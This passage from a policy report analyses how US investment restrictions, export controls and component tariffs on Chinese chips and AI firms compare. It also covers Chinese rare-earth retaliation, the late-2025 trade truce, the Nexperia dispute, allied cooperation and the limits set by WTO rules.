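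A lower threshold would have covered DeepSeek without banning investment in the company with the homework app. But investors often buy into a start-up before anyone knows how large its models will be. Treasury also says military and civilian uses have become harder to separate.

Another argument for wider rules is that companies can move their registration to another country. Rhodium Group's *Bessent Takes a Big Swing with Outbound Investment Controls* describes how Treasury struggled to justify reviewing an investment by the American venture capital firm Benchmark in Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved its legal home to Singapore. The proposal would cover companies whose main business activities are in China or whose management a Chinese person can direct, wherever they are registered.

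Some supporters would also bar Americans from buying listed shares. One commenter on the original rule wanted companies that threaten national security to lose access to all American investors. The case for this is weaker because someone who buys shares on an exchange usually gives the company no advice and pays another shareholder rather than the company. Large purchases can still raise the share price, which makes it cheaper for the company to raise money later.

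The main argument for a narrower rule is that American investors would give up profits while others took their place. If the fund's $20 million stake in the chip designer would have grown to $60 million, and its next-best investment grows to $40 million, the ban costs the fund $20 million. Rhodium Group notes that Treasury worries about the same problem in biotechnology, where European companies could still invest in Chinese research.

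A complete ban would also deprive Treasury of information. Officials learn from notifications which AI companies Americans are financing and on what terms. Under the proposal, no AI deals would be notifiable, so officials would have to learn about small Chinese developers in other ways.

The case for a ban is strongest for private investments in which Americans help run Chinese companies working on advanced chips or large AI models, because Chinese state funds can't easily replace that help. Extending the ban to every company that builds on an AI model would probably add little, since most of those companies don't affect China's ability to train advanced systems. It would also give a small Treasury office many more companies to watch. But a wider ban may also do little harm, because American venture investment in China had already fallen so far by 2022.

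### The three tools compared

Export controls have the best evidence behind them, because they withhold equipment and parts that Chinese companies can't yet replace. Investment restrictions are a useful supplement, especially for start-ups. In the table, "tariff" means a component tariff on Chinese foundational chips, and the last row shows how well each tool slows Chinese AI development.

| | Component tariff | Export controls | Investment restrictions |
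|---|---|---|---|
| What they withhold | Revenue from chips in products sold to Americans | Accelerators, HBM, chipmaking equipment and some rented computing power | American money, advice, contacts and reputation |
| Speed | Slow, because manufacturers must redesign products | Sales can stop within days, but stockpiles may last more than a year | New deals stop at once, but past investments remain |
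| Evasion | False declarations of a chip's origin or value | Smuggling and hidden customers | Unreported deals, foreign funds and companies that move abroad |
| Cost to the United States | Higher prices, tracing and redesign | Lost sales and stronger Chinese competitors | Lost investment profits, legal checks and less knowledge of Chinese companies |
| Strength of evidence | Weak, because little revenue is at stake and other buyers exist | Strong for chip production, uncertain for AI models | Weak, because investment fell before the rule and other money is available |

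## Retaliation, allied cooperation and trade bargaining

The value of these tools also depends on how other governments respond. China can withhold minerals that American factories need. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make equipment and chips that China wants, so American export controls work badly without their help. Since late 2025, Washington and Beijing have bargained over tariffs, minerals and some export controls in the same talks.

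### How China retaliates

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of critical minerals. In December 2024, after President Biden expanded export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which go into semiconductors and weapons. It put export controls on seven rare earths in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, according to Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

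Chinese regulators can also investigate American companies. In September 2025 they opened an anti-dumping case against American analog chips, a category that includes voltage regulators, and said Nvidia appeared to have broken competition law. In August 2026 they began a security review of imported printers and copiers, tightened export controls on drones and their parts, and put six American entities on a countermeasure list. China Daily's *China hits back at US with countermeasures* (2026) presents the August measures as a response to American restrictions on Chinese companies.

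China can also buy less from the United States. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying Micron memory, and in 2026 it held back H200 imports that Washington had approved. In May 2026 it promised to buy at least $17 billion of American farm goods a year, not counting soybeans, but it bought only $3.9 billion in the first seven months of the year, according to NDTV Profit's *Trump-Xi Jinping Summit* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Trump-Xi meeting just kicked can down the road* (2026) notes that Beijing also left soybeans out of its September tariff cuts, which leaves soybeans to bargain over in later talks.

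China's harshest mineral restrictions have followed export controls or very broad tariffs. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says that export controls upset Beijing more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026). A component tariff on $1 billion to $2 billion of Chinese chips a year might therefore provoke a milder response. But even a small response could cost more than the tariff raises, because a shortage of magnets can stop a car factory as easily as a shortage of chips.

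### The October 2025 rare-earth rules

On 9 October 2025 China's Ministry of Commerce issued an export control on goods made in other countries. According to CSET's translation, *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025), it covered certain magnets, parts containing them, and sputtering targets, the blocks of material from which chipmakers deposit thin films onto wafers. A foreign company would need a Chinese permit to export one of these items from its own country if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the item's value. Seven rare earths counted toward this threshold, including dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot.

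Suppose a Japanese company sells a $10,000 motor unit to a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and the unit's magnets contain $12 of Chinese dysprosium and terbium. That exceeds China's threshold of 0.1% of the unit's value, or $10, so the Japanese company would need Beijing's permission to ship the unit to the Netherlands. The usual American threshold for controlled parts in foreign goods is 25%, 250 times as high.

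The ministry would normally refuse permits for military users, companies on its control lists, and subsidiaries those companies own at least 50% of. It would decide case by case on exports for AI research with potential military uses, and on exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with at least 256 layers, and the equipment and materials for both. Chinese officials could therefore have delayed supplies to TSMC or Samsung one application at a time.

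Each seller would also have had to declare to the next buyer what percentage of the item's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths. A component tariff on chips would need similar paperwork, though tracing a metal to 0.1% of a product's value would be even harder than tracing its chips.

The rule on foreign-made goods was due to start on 1 December 2025, but Beijing suspended it on 7 November, as Bloomberg's *China Formalizes Rare Earth Curbs Suspension After Trade Truce* (2025) reports. In November 2026 the ministry extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, according to Reuters' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). It has not repealed the notice. Some older controls have stayed in force throughout, including the April 2025 licensing rules and a ban on exporting dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to the American military.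 The truce left both in place, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2025).

### The subsidiaries rule and the truce

China's October rules came ten days after an American rule on subsidiaries. Before the American rule, a Chinese company on the Entity List needed a licence to buy controlled American goods, but a subsidiary with its own name often didn't. BIS extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by companies on the list. National Law Review's *BIS’s 50% Rule* (2026) explains that their stakes are added together, so a joint venture would fall under the rule if two companies on the list held 30% and 20% of it.

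Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. The United States suspended the subsidiaries rule in exchange for China suspending its rare-earth restrictions, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice (2025) suspended the rule for one year. China also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. It agreed to issue general licences for these minerals, rare earths and graphite to American users and their suppliers, according to Squire Patton Boggs's *BIS issues one year suspension of Affiliates Rule expansion* (2025).

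Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and the two governments extended the truce by two months. They also agreed to lower tariffs on $30 billion of "non-sensitive" goods in each direction, including toys and small appliances from China, according to a White House fact sheet reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Cyprus Mail reports that the United States refused to negotiate over chip controls at the summit. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that BIS then extended its suspension of the subsidiaries rule to match the truce but left the rule unchanged, so the restrictions will return in January unless BIS acts again.

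| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|
| China's October 2025 rare-earth rules | Suspended | Suspension ends 10 January 2027 |
| China's ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | Suspended | Suspension ends 27 January 2027 |
| US subsidiaries rule | Suspended | Suspension ends 10 January 2027 |
| New US duties of 20% on Chinese goods | Proposed | Hearing on 25 January 2027 |
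| Additional Section 301 duty on Chinese chips | 0% | Rate due by 24 May 2027, to start on 23 June |

The chip duty is a bargaining tool. Sheppard Mullin notes that leaving the rate open lets Trump set it higher or lower depending on how the talks go. If the truce ends in January, he will have another four months to decide. According to The Standard's *China warns of 'necessary measures' after new US tariffs* (2026), officials say they could double the proposed 20% duty, which gives Washington another threat.

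### Trading away export controls

The argument for easing export controls in trade talks is that China makes concessions in return. The Busan deal eased China's gallium ban, which predated the subsidiaries rule by ten months, so it did more for American manufacturers than undo the damage of that autumn. If Roberts is right that Beijing cares more about technology than tariffs, American officials could not have won the same relief with tariff cuts alone.

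American officials, however, have complained repeatedly that China is delivering rare-earth magnets too slowly, The Business Times reports, and the September fact sheet still described shortages as a problem to solve. UDN relays a think tank's claim that China's rare-earth exports to the United States fell by 75% in the year after Busan, but this is weak evidence because UDN doesn't name the think tank or give the underlying figures.

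The main objection to the suspension is that BIS wrote the subsidiaries rule to stop listed companies from buying through other companies they own, and nothing agreed at Busan made such purchases less likely. By 10 January 2027 the suspension will have lasted 14 months. If an unlisted subsidiary of a Chinese chipmaker buys an etching machine in that time, the machine will still be in China when the rule returns. The law firm ArentFox Schiff pointed out in 2025 that the treasury secretary announced the suspension in a television interview before BIS had issued anything. A company deciding whether to pay for checks on its customers' ownership could reasonably conclude that the rule was a negotiating position.

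Bargaining with controls also gives each side a reason to create new ones. Beijing wrote a sweeping rule in October 2025, suspended most of it before it took effect, and received a real concession in exchange. It can threaten to bring the rule back whenever the truce comes up for renewal.

Washington has continued to tighten its controls despite the truce. On 16 November 2026, BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of rented accelerators abroad. The think tank IFP had forecast that overseas rental would provide nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. The Ministry of Commerce threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The ministry still extended its suspension of the gallium ban a week later.

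Beijing may only be waiting to retaliate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the ministry, said that China was "having some patience" and had many options, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. Xi also wants stable relations before a Communist Party congress in 2027. China imposed export controls on certain advanced robots and their components on 30 November, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*.

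Tariffs are much better suited to this kind of bargaining, because Washington can restore a duty if China breaks its promise. The strongest export controls, on HBM, advanced accelerators and chipmaking equipment, should therefore stay out of trade talks, even when China offers valuable minerals in return.

### Why the controls need other countries

China wants Dutch lithography machines, South Korean HBM, Taiwanese processors and Japanese equipment, such as the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive chemicals, most of which Tokyo Electron makes. If any one of these countries let its companies sell freely to China, it would open a large gap in the export controls.

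The United States can claim authority over many of these sales because the products depend on American technology. But it needs foreign governments to inspect factories, share customs records and prosecute companies within their borders. Foreign companies would also have an incentive to remove American parts from their products if their governments supported them.

Allied cooperation can limit China's access to chipmaking equipment, but it can take time to arrange. The Dutch government has kept ASML from shipping its most advanced machines to China since 2019. The United States restricted less advanced equipment in October 2022. The Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow in January 2023, but the Dutch licensing rules for newer immersion machines began only that September. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Some of the increase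 came from older orders that ASML was now able to fill, but Chinese chipmakers also had good reason to buy before the rules took effect.

In December 2024 BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, but not South Korea or Taiwan, from a new American control on foreign-made equipment, because the first two had similar rules. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its own control list in June 2025. South Korea has more to lose, because Samsung and SK Hynix make a large share of their ordinary memory in China. The United States used to let them send equipment to those factories without individual licences, but replaced that permission with annual approvals for 2026. The change gives Washington more control and makes it harder for the two companies to plan.

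### What happened to Nexperia

An American rule can hurt an ally, as happened with Nexperia, a Dutch maker of foundational chips. Its Chinese owner, Wingtech, was already on the Entity List, so the subsidiaries rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia on 29 September 2025. The next day the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's major decisions, fearing that the company would move technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant.

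Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain, but that one plant packaged about 70% of its output. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. After the Busan summit, China allowed exports for civilian use, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

This is good evidence for Phillips-Robins's fear that Beijing could use foundational chips as leverage, but it is also a problem for the tariff he proposes. Under a rule based on wafer fabrication, most of Nexperia's chips would count as German or British, so a component tariff would not have encouraged carmakers to replace them. Under a rule based on ownership, the tariff would have applied to these chips, but it would also have penalized factories in Hamburg and Manchester that Europe wants to keep.

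### Tariffs on the same partners

Tariffs can push a partner into cooperating. In an August 2025 trade deal that capped most American duties on its goods at 15%, the European Union said it planned to align its technology security rules with American ones. Two months later Malaysia signed an agreement that went further. If the United States restricted imports from a third country for security reasons, Malaysia would adopt a measure with an equivalent effect or agree on a timetable for one. On paper, that could include a component tariff.

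But a partner that cooperates to avoid a tariff has less reason to continue if the tariff is removed or returns despite its cooperation. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency tariffs behind both deals in February 2026. A month earlier, Trump had threatened duties on eight European countries, including the Netherlands, because they opposed his plan to acquire Greenland. The European Parliament responded by suspending work on the trade deal, and Trump then withdrew the threat.

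Something similar could happen with the November 2026 proposals. BIS tightened accelerator licensing for Malaysia and four other countries, where it needs local help to find smugglers. Nine days later, the administration proposed new tariffs on all five, as well as on Taiwan and the European Union, according to Marketplace's list. The exemptions for Taiwanese and Korean technology limit the damage to the chip trade, but they don't do much to help a Malaysian official justify spending customs officers' time on enforcing American rules.

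Washington also has a harder time asking allies to give up sales to China when it allows American companies to sell advanced chips there. Dutch officials can reasonably ask why ASML should give up Chinese orders when Nvidia may sell H200s to China in return for a 25% duty. Tariff relief would be more useful if Washington tied it to specific enforcement steps, such as sharing shipping records for AI servers, and kept it in place as long as the partner carried them out.

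### A component tariff in several countries

A component tariff would work better if other countries adopted it, because many manufacturers use one design worldwide. For a single design, the break-even rate rises as the taxed share of sales falls. If w is the share of sales in countries with the tariff, the rate that cancels a Chinese discount of d is

t = d/(w(1 − d)).

Suppose Chinese chips are 30% cheaper than the alternatives, and a company sells one version of a product around the world in proportion to GDP. The United States is about a quarter of the world economy, so an American tariff on the chips would have to be 171% to cancel the saving. If the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan adopted the same tariff, it would cover about half the world economy, and 86% would be enough. A company that makes a separate version for the American market would respond to a 43% tariff in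 either case, so cooperation helps most with products like phones, which are expensive to redesign.

Cooperation would also spread the cost of tracing chips. A router maker could collect one set of foundry declarations and use it in every participating country, provided those countries agreed on what makes a chip Chinese. South Korea would object to a rule based on where chips are fabricated, because it would tax memory that Samsung and SK Hynix make in China. A rule based on ownership would exempt that memory but do nothing to move production out of China.

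Partners would have to accept the risk of retaliation too. When the European Union put duties on Chinese electric cars in 2024, China responded with trade cases against European brandy, pork and dairy products. In April 2024, the United States and the European Union said they might develop joint measures on foundational chips, but neither has adopted a component tariff.

### The limits in trade law

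World Trade Organization (WTO) rules are a bigger obstacle for partners than for the United States. Members promise not to charge tariffs above agreed maximums or treat one member's goods worse than another's. Under the Information Technology Agreement, the United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have set those maximums at zero for chips, computers and much telecommunications equipment. A $6 duty on a Vietnamese router because it contains Chinese chips would probably break both promises.

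WTO rules allow extra duties on subsidized or unfairly cheap imports after an investigation. Those duties normally apply to the subsidized product when it crosses the border, so they suit a Chinese chip imported by itself. Extending them to a chip soldered into a router from another country would be much harder to defend.

Governments could instead claim the WTO's national security exception. In 2022 WTO panels rejected that defence for the American steel and aluminium tariffs, because the United States had not imposed them during a war or comparable emergency in international relations. The United States appealed to the WTO's appellate body, which no longer functions, so the rulings did not become binding. The European Union and Japan could not block a ruling this way in a case brought by China, because all three have joined an alternative appeal system. If they lost and kept the tariff,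 China could get WTO permission to retaliate.

Other countries might therefore prefer to bar their governments from buying products that contain chips from named Chinese companies, as the United States will from December 2027. Trade rules leave more room for this than for a tariff, and a common list of companies would be easier to agree on than a common duty. However, a ban would affect a smaller market because it would cover only government purchases.

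### Where the Chinese chips would go

A tariff in one country encourages Chinese chipmakers to sell more in others. In 2025 China's exports to the United States fell by about a fifth, but its total exports grew. If American buyers left, Chinese foundries could offer lower prices to factories making appliances for Europe or India, and non-Chinese foundries would lose some of those customers.

Trade diversion can spread a tariff from one country to another without any agreement. After the United States taxed steel in 2018, the European Union introduced its own import limits because it feared that diverted steel would flood its market. European officials might react the same way to cheap chips, but they would find a surge harder to spot in advance because most of the chips would arrive inside finished goods.

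A coordinated tariff would leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer markets, although China would remain by far the most important one. SMIC sells little outside China and America, so European and Japanese tariffs would affect it mainly through Chinese-made goods sold abroad. Coordination would do more to prevent dependence on Chinese chips than to reduce the money available for Chinese AI.

It would also send manufacturers from several countries to the same non-Chinese foundries at once. After the tariffs of 2018 and 2019, American companies took three years on average to find a new supplier elsewhere in Asia, according to research cited by Mint. If the chip shortage that SMIC's co-chief executive expects lasts until 2028, a high duty introduced in several countries in 2027 would mostly raise prices. Governments could agree on the rate and the origin rule early but apply the duty first to new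 product designs, which don't yet depend on a Chinese supplier.
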